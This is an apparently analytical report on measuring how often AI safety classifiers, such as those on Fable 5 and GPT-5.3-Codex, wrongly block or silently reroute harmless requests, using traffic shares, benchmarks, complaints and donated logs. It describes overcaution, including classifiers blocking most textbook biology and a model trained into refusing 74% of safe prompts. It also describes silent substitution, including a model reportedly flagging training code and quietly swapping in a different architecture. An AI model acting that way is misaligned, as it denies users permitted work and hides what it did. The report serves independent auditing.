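*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* groups high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine as benign subjects that border on what the classifiers guard, and reports that Fable 5 blocked 32 of 45 questions in them, or 71%. Suppose 3% of sessions consist of one such question and the classifier never triggers on anything else. Then *R* is 0.03 × 0.71, or about 2.1%. A classifier that blocks most textbook biology and chemistry questions could therefore trigger in well under 5% of sessions.

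The result depends heavily on the share, which is hypothetical here. The ranges below come from the 95% interval for 32 out of 45 (57% to 82%).

| Share of sessions with such a question | Percentage points added to the overall rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.6–0.8 |
| 3% | 2.1 | 1.7–2.5 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 2.8–4.1 |
| 7% | 5.0 | 4.0–5.8 |
| 9% | 6.4 | 5.1–7.4 |
| 12% | 8.5 | 6.8–9.9 |

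The estimate reaches Anthropic's 5% ceiling when the share is about 7%. Because 45 questions are a small sample, the share would have to be at least about 9% to put the whole range above the ceiling and clearly contradict the claim.

The share of sessions needed to reach the ceiling would be lower if each affected session had several such questions. With three per session, judged independently by the classifier, 98% of affected sessions would have at least one block, and a share of 5.1% would be enough. But the share can't be lower than 5%, because a topic can't cause fallbacks in more sessions than it appears in.

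Using the 71% also means assuming that users ask about the three subjects equally often. The contribution would be 3.0 points if all of the 3% were high-school biology, where Fable 5 blocked every question, and 1.6 points if it were all college medicine.

### How precise the estimate is

Two samples contribute to the error in *R*: the probe's questions and the conversations used to estimate the traffic shares. If the probe has *n*ₖ questions in topic *k* and the shares come from *N* conversations, then approximately

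variance of *R* = Σ *w*ₖ² × *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)/*n*ₖ + (Σ *w*ₖ × *r*ₖ² − *R*²)/*N*

In the example with a 3% share, the first term gives a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. If the share came from a million conversations, the second term would give only about 0.01. Sampling error in the traffic shares is therefore negligible when a vendor calculates its published shares from a large sample. The shares can still be badly wrong if they describe different users or define topics differently, and the formula does not capture that error.

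The first term has the same flaw as the textbook margin of error, because it is zero for any topic in which the probe found no blocks. The June probe found none in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, which in the example stand in for the other 97% of traffic. Their true rate could be as high as 7.9%, which would add 7.6 points to the overall rate. The extremes of both ranges put the overall rate anywhere from 1.7% to about 10%. The auditor could then neither confirm nor contradict the vendor's figure from the probe, even if they knew the traffic shares exactly.

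About 145 unrelated questions without a block would have kept the upper end below 5%. A fixed number of questions gives the most precise overall rate when each topic receives questions in proportion to *w*ₖ × √(*r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)). Suppose one topic makes up 3% of traffic, and the classifier blocks 71% of questions on that topic and 0.5% of all others. About five-sixths of the test questions should then be on other topics. The June probe put only 45 of its 120 questions there, which is sensible for comparing topics but poor for estimating an overall rate.

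### Public evidence on what people ask

No vendor appears to publish what share of its traffic involves the topics its classifiers cover. Several sources report what people use chatbots for, but they divide the traffic into different categories.

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports in which Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to tasks from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation does. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that life, physical and social science tasks made up 7.4% of sampled Claude.ai conversations in August 2025, up from 6.3% in January. Computing tasks made up 37% and education tasks 13%.

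The science category is both too wide and too narrow for auditing a biology classifier. It includes physics and social science, but it probably excludes much of the biology that the classifier screens, because a pupil's homework question would usually count as education and a nurse's question as healthcare.

Later editions show how quickly the mix changes. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers November 2025, reported that the science share had fallen on both Claude.ai and the API, while education had risen to 15% on Claude.ai. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a million conversations each from Claude.ai and the API between 5 and 12 February 2026. It found that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations in three months, and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes the change partly to winter holidays and partly to an influx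 of casual users.

All of these samples predate Fable 5, and people choose different models for different work. In February, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, then the most capable class of Claude model, for 55% of computing tasks but 45% of educational ones. If people treat Fable the same way, homework questions make up a smaller share of its traffic than of Claude.ai's overall. Model choice also varies by product. Anthropic (2026) reported in its June edition that Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork.

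**ChatGPT.** OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) samples messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but not enterprise accounts or Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical use. OpenAI sorts messages mainly by what the user wants done, so a question about a virus could fall into any of four categories: practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (22.0%), writing (21.5%) or technical help (8.5%). These are OpenAI's global shares as cited in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

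Separate OpenAI figures, reported in EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*, show that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health and that about a quarter of the 800 million weekly users send at least one such message each week. More than 40 million people do so every day, a figure also reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

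Health questions make up 5% of messages but come from a quarter of weekly users, so blocking them would affect a larger share of users than of messages. If a classifier blocked 71% of health messages and nothing else, it would block about 3.6% of all messages. Even if each person who asks about health did so only once a week, about 18% of weekly users would have a message blocked.

**OpenRouter** resells access to hundreds of models through one interface, mostly to developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Starting in May 2025, OpenRouter labelled topics by running an automated classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

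Programming made up more than half of all tokens by late 2025, and programming and technology together made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to October 2026, puts programming at half of classified tokens and technology at a fifth. The other ten categories make up the remaining 30% or so.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that 80.4% of the "science" category was about machine learning and AI, which an auditor could easily miss. The category made up about 10% of the traffic to Google's models. Treating all of that as biology and chemistry would add 7.1 percentage points to the estimated block rate. If the platform-wide proportion holds for Google, only about 2% of its traffic was other science, which would add at most 1.4 points.

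Token shares also give too little weight to short questions. In Anthropic's June data, a typical work conversation that produced an explanation used about a fifth of the median number of tokens, while one that built an app used more than three times the median. The app conversation therefore counts as much as about 15 explanations, although either kind could trigger a classifier. OpenRouter also labels a prompt from at most its first 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens, while the average prompt has more than 6,000 tokens. Anthropic's classifiers read the whole input, so a virology paper at the end of a long prompt could trigger them without affecting OpenRouter's label.

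**Released conversations.** Public collections such as WildChat let outsiders read what people wrote and sort it by the classifier's own topics, but they can differ greatly from a vendor's traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that practical guidance made up 14.7% of WildChat's Australian conversations, about half of OpenAI's global figure of 28.8%. Writing and self-expression made up a larger share. If a classifier blocked one in ten requests for practical guidance and nothing else, its overall block rate would be 1.5% on the WildChat conversations and 2.9% on OpenAI's global traffic.

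Some of that difference could reflect Australian habits, since use varies by country. In the four-country study, Brazil had the highest share of health and self-care conversations and the lowest share of programming. Another collection, InVivoGPT, contains study participants' conversations with ChatGPT. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 10.1% of the collection concerns health and another 5.7% mental health, and that both topics grew as participants became used to the system. That health share is about twice OpenAI's figure. People who agree to share their conversations may differ from other users, and the two studies may define health differently.

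### What the shares imply for Fable 5

Applying the probe's 71% to the nearest category in each source gives results on both sides of the ceiling.

| Source | What it counts | Nearest category | Share | Points added at a 71% block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | Claude.ai conversations, August 2025 | Life, physical and social science | 7.4% | 5.3 |
| EMARKETER, from OpenAI's data | ChatGPT messages | Health | Just over 5% | 3.6 |
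| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Participants' ChatGPT conversations | Health | 10.1% | 7.2 |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens on Google's models, 2025 | Science other than machine learning and AI | About 2% | 1.4 |

The figures of 5.3 and 7.2 don't refute Anthropic's claim. For the science category on Claude.ai to reach the 7% threshold, 95% of it would have to be biology or chemistry. The InVivoGPT figure comes from another company's product and a self-selected group, and its health questions may be much less likely to trigger the classifier than exam questions.

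A more careful guess adds up the kinds of conversation in which biology appears. Suppose that a third of Claude.ai's science conversations and a tenth of its education conversations are about biology or chemistry. Those make up 3.7% of all conversations and, at a 71% block rate, contribute 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate. If another 5% are health questions, as on ChatGPT, and Fable 5 blocks them as often as college medicine questions (53%), they also contribute 2.7 points. The total for Claude.ai would be 5.3%, slightly above the ceiling.

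This would be compatible with the launch claim, because Anthropic gave a figure for all sessions without a breakdown by surface. If half of the sessions came from coding tools and 1% of those had a fallback, the combined rate would be about 3.2%. Chat users could therefore plausibly have had a fallback in more than 5% of sessions while the published average stayed below 5%, although these assumptions are too loose to determine the actual rate on Claude.ai.

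The same calculation isn't possible for cybersecurity, because none of these sources reports its share separately. The closest category is computing, which includes penetration testing but also web design and ordinary debugging. Computing made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 and 46% of API traffic in November 2025.

The June block rates are also out of date for biology. In August, Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology fallbacks. If that cut applies equally to the three groups of exam questions, a 3% share would now add about 0.3 points instead of 2.1, and the share would have to be 47% to reach the ceiling.

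### Exam questions as stand-ins for users' questions

Reweighting corrects for how often a topic comes up, but it assumes that the probe's questions are typical of what users ask within that topic. For health, the choice of test set affects the estimate more than sampling error does. The table below applies the block rates from the June probe and the July study by Okonkwo and colleagues, assuming that health makes up 5% of traffic.

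| Questions that stand in for users' health questions | Blocked on Fable 5 | Points added at a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology images (VQA-RAD and SLAKE) | 0% | 0 |
| US medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 17% | 0.9 |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 20% | 1.0 |
| College medicine (MMLU) | 53% | 2.7 |
| Rare-disease diagnosis (RareBench) | 99% | 5.0 |

All five sets contain legitimate medical questions, yet the estimate ranges from zero to the vendor's ceiling depending on the set. Few users write questions like the ones in these sets. A parent asking whether to worry about a child's three-day fever uses everyday words and may add the child's age and what the pharmacist said. An exam question on the same illness is more likely to mention the organism or the biochemical pathway. If such terms trigger the classifier, the block rate on exam questions will be higher than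 the rate on everyday health questions, but it could be lower than the rate on researchers' questions, which are more technical than an undergraduate exam.

Auditors could reduce this problem by sending benign messages from a public collection such as WildChat. The wording would be natural, but the people who wrote the messages would not be the vendor's customers, and that difference can matter. Cunningham and colleagues tuned classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat, but the refusal rates of two of them differed by a factor of almost two on Anthropic's own traffic. A conversion from WildChat rates that worked for one would have been badly wrong for the other.

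In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tuned safeguards to block 1% of 805 general instructions, but that rate also did not hold on other collections of harmless prompts.

### Long sessions and changing behaviour

The estimator treats each session as a single question on a single topic. That assumption is reasonable for someone who asks a chat app about protein, but not for an agent that works for an hour. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork. After that prompt, the agent may call the model dozens of times, and the classifiers check the model's input each time.

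If each session made 60 calls, and each call had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, about 5.8% of sessions would have at least one block, but a test using single questions would measure a rate of only 0.1%. A session labeled as programming could also trigger the biology classifier if it included a file of gene sequences.

Trigger rates also change as users adapt to the classifier. Suppose biology and chemistry make up 7% of sessions at launch and the classifier blocks 71% of them, for an overall rate of 5.0%. If half of the biology and chemistry sessions then move to a competitor, these topics fall to 3.6% of the remaining traffic and the overall rate falls to 2.6%. The vendor could truthfully report that its trigger rate had nearly halved, although the classifier was no more accurate. Retries raise the rate, since a user who rewords a blocked question three times may add three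 more triggers.

Traffic shares from after a classifier's launch are better for checking the vendor's current trigger rate, but shares from before the launch are better for estimating how much legitimate work the classifier obstructs, because they include questions that people have since given up asking.

Traffic changes with the calendar even when users don't react to the classifier. Anthropic reported that personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical questions. Tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, when many students in the northern hemisphere had finished their courses, so the same classifier might well have blocked a larger share of sessions in October. An auditor should use traffic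 shares from the same weeks as the trigger rate, and at least cover whole weeks.

### Bounds for topics nobody has tested

Probes never cover every topic. An auditor can still limit the overall rate by assuming the best and worst cases for the rest. Let *S* be the sum of *w*ₖ × *r*ₖ over the topics the probe covered, *u* the share of traffic it didn't cover, and *x* the unknown block rate in that share. Then

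*R* = *S* + *u* × *x*

Since *x* must be between 0 and 1, *R* must be between *S* and *S* + *u*.

If 3% of sessions are biology and chemistry with a 71% block rate, 60% are topics with no blocks, and the remaining 37% are computing tasks that nobody has tested, then *S* is 2.1% and the overall rate is between 2.1% and 39.1%. No result for computing could bring the rate below the lower bound, so a lower bound of 6% would contradict a vendor's ceiling of 5% without any test of the remaining topics. The upper bound of 39.1% is too high to support the vendor's claim.

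A modest number of extra questions can lower the upper bound. If 300 representative coding requests produced no blocks, *x* would probably be at most 1%, and the upper bound would fall to 2.5%. But it is hard to make the questions representative. The binary-string puzzles of Ozelim and Zenil, for example, resemble little of what programmers ask. Fable 5 refused 16% of them, so if an auditor used them instead, computing alone would add 5.9 points.

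If the vendor's ceiling of 5% is correct, the same formula implies that the average block rate for the untested 37% can't exceed (5 − 2.1)/37, or about 7.8%. As with biology at launch, the average could be this low even if the classifier blocked every request from a small group, such as security professionals.

These bounds treat the shares and the tested block rates as exact. To allow for error in both, the auditor can calculate the lower bound from the lowest plausible values and the upper bound from the highest. If biology and chemistry make up between 2% and 10% of traffic, and their block rate is between 57% and 82%, they add between 1.1 and 8.2 points. On that evidence, Anthropic's launch claim could have been false, or true by a wide margin. More precise estimates of the traffic shares would narrow the range more than additional biology questions would. Fixing the block rate at 71%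 would still leave a range of 1.4 to 7.1 points, while fixing the share at 3% would shrink it to between 1.7 and 2.5.

### Why over-refusal benchmarks don't give a field rate

Researchers have also built benchmarks to catch refusals of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that contain words or topics associated with harm, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench is a larger benchmark of the same kind, with prompts that a language model generated to look toxic but be harmless.

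Both test sets contain prompts chosen because they are likely to cause mistakes. A score of 20% on XSTest means a system refused a fifth of such prompts. To calculate a refusal rate for all traffic, an auditor would need to know how often real users send similar prompts and how often the system refuses everything else. If borderline prompts made up 0.1% of traffic, a 20% refusal rate on them would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

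The benchmarks are much better at detecting differences between systems or between versions of one system. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political persuasion. In the version with the fewest unsafe answers, refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. This is strong evidence that the training made the model far too cautious, though users would not have had 74% of their ordinary requests refused.

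A ranking on borderline prompts may not hold for ordinary ones. Suppose system A refuses 20% of borderline prompts and 0.01% of all others, while system B refuses 10% and 0.5%. B does better on the benchmark. But if borderline prompts are 0.1% of traffic, A refuses about 0.03% of all requests and B about 0.51%, so B's users get 17 times as many refusals.

The benchmark's topics also have to match the classifier's. A system could pass every XSTest prompt and still block high-school biology, because XSTest checks for overreaction to alarming words, and a question about natural selection in giraffes contains none. López-Ávila and colleagues tested their own model with pairs of prompts on the same political subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Adding similar pairs to the training data cut wrongful refusals on the test from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals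 fell only from 92% to 88%. Pairs on virology or vulnerability research could show how well a safety classifier distinguishes prompts it should block from similar ones it should allow, but converting the result into a trigger rate would still require knowing what share of real traffic is close to the boundary between the two.

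## User complaints and donated logs

Users run into blocks that no test set contains, and some report them. These reports have exposed reroutes that vendors had not clearly announced, but they can't show how common the reroutes are. Auditors can measure that with logs pooled from consenting users, because the logs also record the requests that went through.

### A fallback on "hello"

Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, complained in issue 66657 of Claude Code's public bug tracker that his sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 even on "hello!". Hyrax (2026) dates the complaint to 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 launched. The evidence was a "model_refusal_fallback" event, which The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes as a silent switch.

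The greeting can't have been the whole cause, or everyone who greeted the model would have had the same problem. The text Claude Code sends along with a message can include standing instructions the user saved in a file named CLAUDE.md. MCP Directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code* warns that this file, or the settings that connect Claude Code to outside tools, can cause a fallback on the first message. Someone who models infectious diseases could easily have biological terms in either place, and at launch the classifier blocked nearly all biology.

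That explanation is plausible but unproven. Biology may not have been the category involved, because Fable 5 also had a classifier for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Code Newsletter reports that, according to Anthropic's prompting guide, instructions to "show your thinking" raise the fallback rate. An old instruction of that kind in a settings file could therefore have triggered a fallback, just as a paragraph about malaria could have.

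Famulare could narrow down the cause of the fallback by sending the same greeting four times, with his usual settings and with empty ones, from both his own account and a new one. If the fallback occurred only with his usual settings, on both accounts, the surrounding text would be the cause. If it occurred only on his own account, whatever the settings, the cause would be the account.

The Executive Brief's headline combines this complaint with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. But that figure covers fallbacks of every kind, and readers can't determine from it or from Famulare's report how often "hello" causes one.

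### GPT-5.2 in the Codex logs

In February 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, found that some of their requests were going to an older model. On 5 February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had said that automated classifiers would look for suspicious cybersecurity activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's newest coding model. It warned that developers and security professionals "may be impacted" while OpenAI calibrated the classifiers, but did not mention rerouting or estimate how many people the classifiers would affect.

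A week later, a Pro subscriber asked on the forum Hacker News whether OpenAI was silently sending requests to GPT-5.2. According to the post, *Ask HN* (2026), Codex had worked normally in the morning but became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and found an entry from 20:41 UTC on 12 February that listed the answering model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The subscriber also linked to issue 11561 in Codex's public bug tracker.

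OpenAI appears to have attributed the reroutes to its cybersecurity checks. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pasted what looks like text from the company. According to the text, people could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to add notices about reroutes to all its Codex products. If the text is authentic, at least some of those products did not yet have such notices.

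A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter said instead that a bug had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse and that OpenAI had since fixed it. The OpenAI announcement they quoted does not mention a bug. Both accounts could be right, since a bug in the checks would have sent more people through a rerouting system that OpenAI had built on purpose. In a later comment on the *Ask HN* page, a user wrote that the problem had returned even though they had verified their identity, so verification did not reliably prevent it.

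OpenAI has described the scale of the impact only in general terms. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026), an automated summary of OpenAI's documentation, says the company expected minimal impact on users. OpenAI expects the API's separate safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic. Neither description rules out a high rate among people who do security work.

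### What a complaint can establish

A single genuine log entry proves that a reroute happened. The entry in *Ask HN* is much better evidence than the subscriber's impression that the tool was slower, because it includes the model's name and an identifier that OpenAI could look up. Anyone can fake a pasted log line, but faking would be unlikely if several users independently posted similar entries.

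Impressions alone are a poor guide to which model answered. The *Ask HN* subscriber noticed the switch to GPT-5.2 because Codex slowed down, but a user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* found the new model about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex and suspected heavy demand. A slow reply could therefore come from either model.

Complaints about worse answers are just as ambiguous, because safety classifiers are not the only possible cause. Fortune reported that earlier in 2026, developers had complained about a decline in Claude Code after Anthropic quietly changed the tool. The day after Fable 5's launch, according to Code Newsletter, a developer said the model had flagged his training code and quietly substituted a completely different architecture. Fable 5's hidden safeguard against frontier model development could have caused this, but the model could also have made an ordinary mistake.

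Complaints also help date a change. ThreatCluster says OpenAI announced rerouting to GPT-5.2 on 9 July 2026, but the *Ask HN* log shows such a reroute almost five months earlier. July may be when OpenAI revised a help page. The first logged complaint gives only the latest possible start, because earlier reroutes may have gone unnoticed; the *Ask HN* subscriber found the reroute only after turning on logging.

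### Why complaints give no rate

Let *C* be the number of complaints, *U* the number of sessions, *t* the share of sessions with a trigger, and *r* the share of those sessions that lead to a complaint. Then

*C* = *U* × *t* × *r*

Outsiders can count *C* but usually know neither *U* nor *r*, so many trigger rates could produce the same number of complaints. The table shows this for 100 complaints in a week.

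| Sessions that week | Share of affected sessions reported | Implied trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 1% | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 million | 1% | 0.1% |

Changes in the number of complaints are also hard to interpret. If news coverage leads five times as many affected users to report a block, complaints rise fivefold even though the classifier hasn't changed. Complaints may also fall because people have given up reporting a familiar problem.

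The users who complain are an unrepresentative sample of the users affected. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 programmers and 9,000 other users, and 5% of the programmers but only 0.1% of the others file a report. Programmers would then file 50 of the 59 reports, or 85%, though they make up only 10% of the affected users. Public bug trackers probably have a similar bias, because most people who use a chat app have never opened a bug tracker.

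Silent reroutes are almost entirely missing. A user who doesn't know that another model answered has nothing specific to report, so *r* is close to zero for the cases where outsiders most need independent evidence.

### Lessons from drug-safety reporting

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects. Doctors and patients report suspected reactions voluntarily, and regulators rarely know how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported.

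In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had estimated the share of reactions that went unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At the median, 100 reports would correspond to about 1,700 reactions, but at the ends of that range, to about 560 or 5,000. Even after measuring under-reporting many times, drug safety researchers can't estimate the number of reactions from reports with much precision.

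The uncertainty is probably greater for classifier blocks. Hazell and Shakir found a lower median under-reporting rate, 85%, in studies of specific serious reactions, so severity seems to make a report more likely. Most blocks are a minor nuisance, and a user can often rephrase the question in less time than it takes to complain.

Drug regulators get around part of the problem by looking for disproportionate reporting. They check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports, rather than estimating how often the drug causes it. The same calculation works for complaints about models. The counts below are invented.

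| | Harmless request blocked as cybersecurity | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 60 | 140 |
| Older models | 50 | 950 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the two rows:

(60 / 140) / (50 / 950) ≈ 8.1

If the new model's users complained about the same things as everyone else, the ratio would be about 1. A ratio of 8 is a good reason to test the new model's cybersecurity classifier.

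This method tolerates a great deal of under-reporting. If users of the new model are three times as likely to report any problem, both numbers in the first row triple and the ratio stays the same. The ratio also stays the same if all users are twice as likely to report a cybersecurity block as a billing error, because both numbers in the first column double.

The method fails when something affects only one cell of the table. A widely shared post about cybersecurity blocks on the new model might double the 60 reports to 120, which would raise the ratio to 16. Fixing an unrelated bug would also raise the ratio to 16 if it halved the new model's 140 other complaints. The classifier would be no stricter in either case, so a high ratio can justify a probe, but the probe is still needed to check whether the classifier changed.

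### Capture-recapture across two channels

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Complaint channels could in principle take the place of the two catches. If *n*₁ affected users complain on a bug tracker, *n*₂ complain on a forum and *m* complain on both, the estimated number of affected users is

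*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With 200 people on the tracker, 150 on the forum and 30 on both, the estimate is 1,000 affected users. A fifth of the forum users (30 of 150) are also on the tracker, so the 200 people on the tracker are probably a fifth of all affected users.

This holds only if complaining in one place doesn't make a person more or less likely to complain in the other. Suppose the true number is 1,000, but many people who file a bug also post about it on the forum, so that 90 appear on both. The estimate falls to 333. If most people instead choose one channel and stop there, leaving an overlap of only 10, it rises to 3,000. In general, the formula multiplies the true number by

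share of affected users who post on the forum / share of bug reporters who post on the forum

Outsiders can't calculate this factor, because the numerator requires the number of affected users that they are trying to find.

Dependence can also arise without anyone following a link from one channel to the other, because some users are more likely to report than others. If 100 of the 1,000 affected users are keen reporters with a 50% chance of using each channel, and the other 900 have a 2% chance, each channel would receive about 68 complainants, and about 25 people would appear in both. The estimate would be only about 180 affected users because it mostly reflects the keen reporters.

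The Codex case has clear signs of dependence. The *Ask HN* post sent readers to the bug tracker, and another comment on the page asked the poster not to submit the question several times within a few minutes. Repeated posts inflate *n*₁ or *n*₂ unless the auditor removes them, which is hard when people use different names on different sites. Response identifiers in Codex's logs could help match reports of the same event, but few complaints include them.

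A third independent channel would let the auditor estimate some of the dependence between pairs of channels, but it wouldn't reveal people who never complain, including everyone who missed a silent reroute. Since keen reporters and shared links both lower the estimate, capture-recapture would be more useful as a rough lower limit on the number of people who noticed a problem. To turn that into a rate, the auditor would also need the total number of users.

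### Logs that contain a denominator

Donated logs avoid much of this difficulty because they include sessions without a trigger. If 500 participants donate logs of 20,000 sessions and 1,000 of those contain a trigger, the trigger rate for this group is 5%, and auditors don't have to guess how many triggers went unreported.

Donated logs could come from individual users, from companies that use the models through the API, or from intermediaries such as OpenRouter that pass requests to several vendors. Intermediaries have by far the most data and can compare vendors, but their customers are mostly developers. An intermediary may also automatically resend a refused request to another provider, and an auditor then has to link the attempts to avoid counting it twice.

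As of early December 2026, no company, intermediary or research group appears to regularly publish refusal or fallback rates from customer traffic. Public collections of chatbot conversations show that people will share their logs, but researchers built those collections to study what people ask, not to record classifier decisions.

A panel should recruit people before asking whether a classifier has ever blocked them. Recruiting from a thread about reroutes would fill the panel with people who have had trouble. A commercial survey company could instead supply a broad sample of users, with extra biologists and security professionals because a random sample would contain too few of them to measure separately.

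**Fields.** A panel can do without most of what a conversation contains.

| Field to keep | Use |
|---|---|
| Date, surface and software version | Detects changes in the classifier or the app |
| Model requested and model that answered | Identifies reroutes |
| Refusal signal and category | Separates classifier blocks from refusals by the model |
| Number of requests in each session | Allows rates per request as well as per session |
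| Random codes for the user and employer | Shows how far triggers cluster |
| Topic label | Allows weighting by topic |
| Whether saved instructions or outside tools were active | Tests for causes like the one suspected in issue 66657 |

Participants need to switch on logging at the start, since they may be unable to recover the records later.

A small program on the participant's computer could assign the topic label, delete the text and send only the fields in the table. This would also protect people who never agreed to take part, such as a client whose contract the participant pasted into a chat. The researchers would still have to merge rare combinations of fields, because a record of a virologist at a small company could identify that person even without the text.

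Once the text is deleted, nobody can judge whether a blocked request was harmless, which makes mistakes hard to measure. The program could show participants their own blocked requests before deletion and ask them to classify each one. Some participants might also agree to send redacted examples to independent reviewers, who could check those judgements against the vendor's written policy. People are less likely to share an embarrassing or incriminating request than a harmless one, so the donated examples would probably overstate the share of triggers that were false.

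People who plan to misuse a model are unlikely to join a panel that records their sessions, so almost all of the panel's requests should be benign. The classifier's trigger rate per request on the panel would then be close to its false-positive rate, except for security and biology professionals whose legitimate work the vendor intends to block. Participants may also avoid sensitive subjects because they know researchers are watching, which would lower both rates.

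If a panel has a larger share of specialists than the vendor's user base, the overall trigger rate has to give each specialist less weight. Suppose 400 of a panel's 1,000 members are specialists, but specialists make up only 5% of the vendor's users. The classifier triggers in 12% of specialists' sessions and 1% of everyone else's. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the unweighted rate is 5.4%, while the weighted rate is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.6%.

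Unequal weights reduce precision. If *w* is each person's weight, the panel is worth about

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

equally weighted people, which is 662 here instead of 1,000. The 5% share is also hard to find, since vendors don't publish how many of their users are specialists. A survey of the general population could estimate it, with its own margin of error.

### How many independent sessions a panel is worth

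Sessions from the same person resemble one another. A virologist will have many blocks and an accountant hardly any, so the fortieth session from either tells the auditor little that the first 39 did not. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of sessions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between sessions from the same person. The effective sample size is the total number of sessions divided by the design effect, as with repeated questions in a probe.

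Take the earlier example of a classifier that triggers in 41% of sessions for a tenth of users and in 1% for the rest, an average of 5%. The correlation is the variance of the users' own rates, divided by the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome:

*ρ* = [0.1 × (0.41 − 0.05)² + 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.05)²] / (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

If 500 people donate 40 sessions each, the design effect is about 12.8, and the panel's 20,000 sessions give about as much information as 1,560 independent ones. For an estimated trigger rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is then 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3.9% and 6.1%. An auditor who treated all the sessions as independent would report a margin of only 0.3 points.

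Collecting more sessions from the same people would barely help:

| Panel | Total sessions | Equivalent independent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people, 40 sessions each | 20,000 | 1,560 |
| 500 people, 80 sessions each | 40,000 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 people, 40 sessions each | 40,000 | 3,120 |

However long the study runs, 500 people can never provide more information than 500/*ρ*, or about 1,650, independent sessions. Recruiting more people is therefore a better use of money than following the same ones for longer, unless the aim is to detect changes over time.

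Company logs have the same weakness on a larger scale, because employees share tools, settings and subjects. If 20 companies each donate 10,000 requests and *ρ* is only 0.05, the 200,000 requests are equivalent to about 400 independent ones, far too few to measure a trigger rate below 1% accurately.

A vendor's enforcement rules can raise the correlation further. If a customer has not given OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, a suspension from OpenAI's specialist cybersecurity models can cover the whole organisation. With identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. One employee's requests could therefore cause errors for a thousand colleagues at a company that doesn't use identifiers, but for nobody else at a company that does. A panel should record whether its companies use these identifiers, and count each suspension as one event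 in addition to counting the errors it caused.

### Precedents from YouTube and Facebook

Mozilla used donated data to study YouTube's recommendations. Its RegretsReporter browser extension let people report videos they wished they hadn't watched. *YouTube Regrets* (Mozilla, 2021) describes 3,362 reports from 1,662 of the 37,380 volunteers who installed the extension. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos.

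Only about one in 22 people who chose to install the reporting tool filed a report. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, so this ratio doesn't measure under-reporting, but it does show how much a study loses when it depends on people pressing a button to report.

For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla redesigned the extension to collect recommendations automatically. Mozilla gathered more than 567 million of them from 22,722 people and tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons worked. When a participant rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback or, for a control group, none. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended similar videos to each group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

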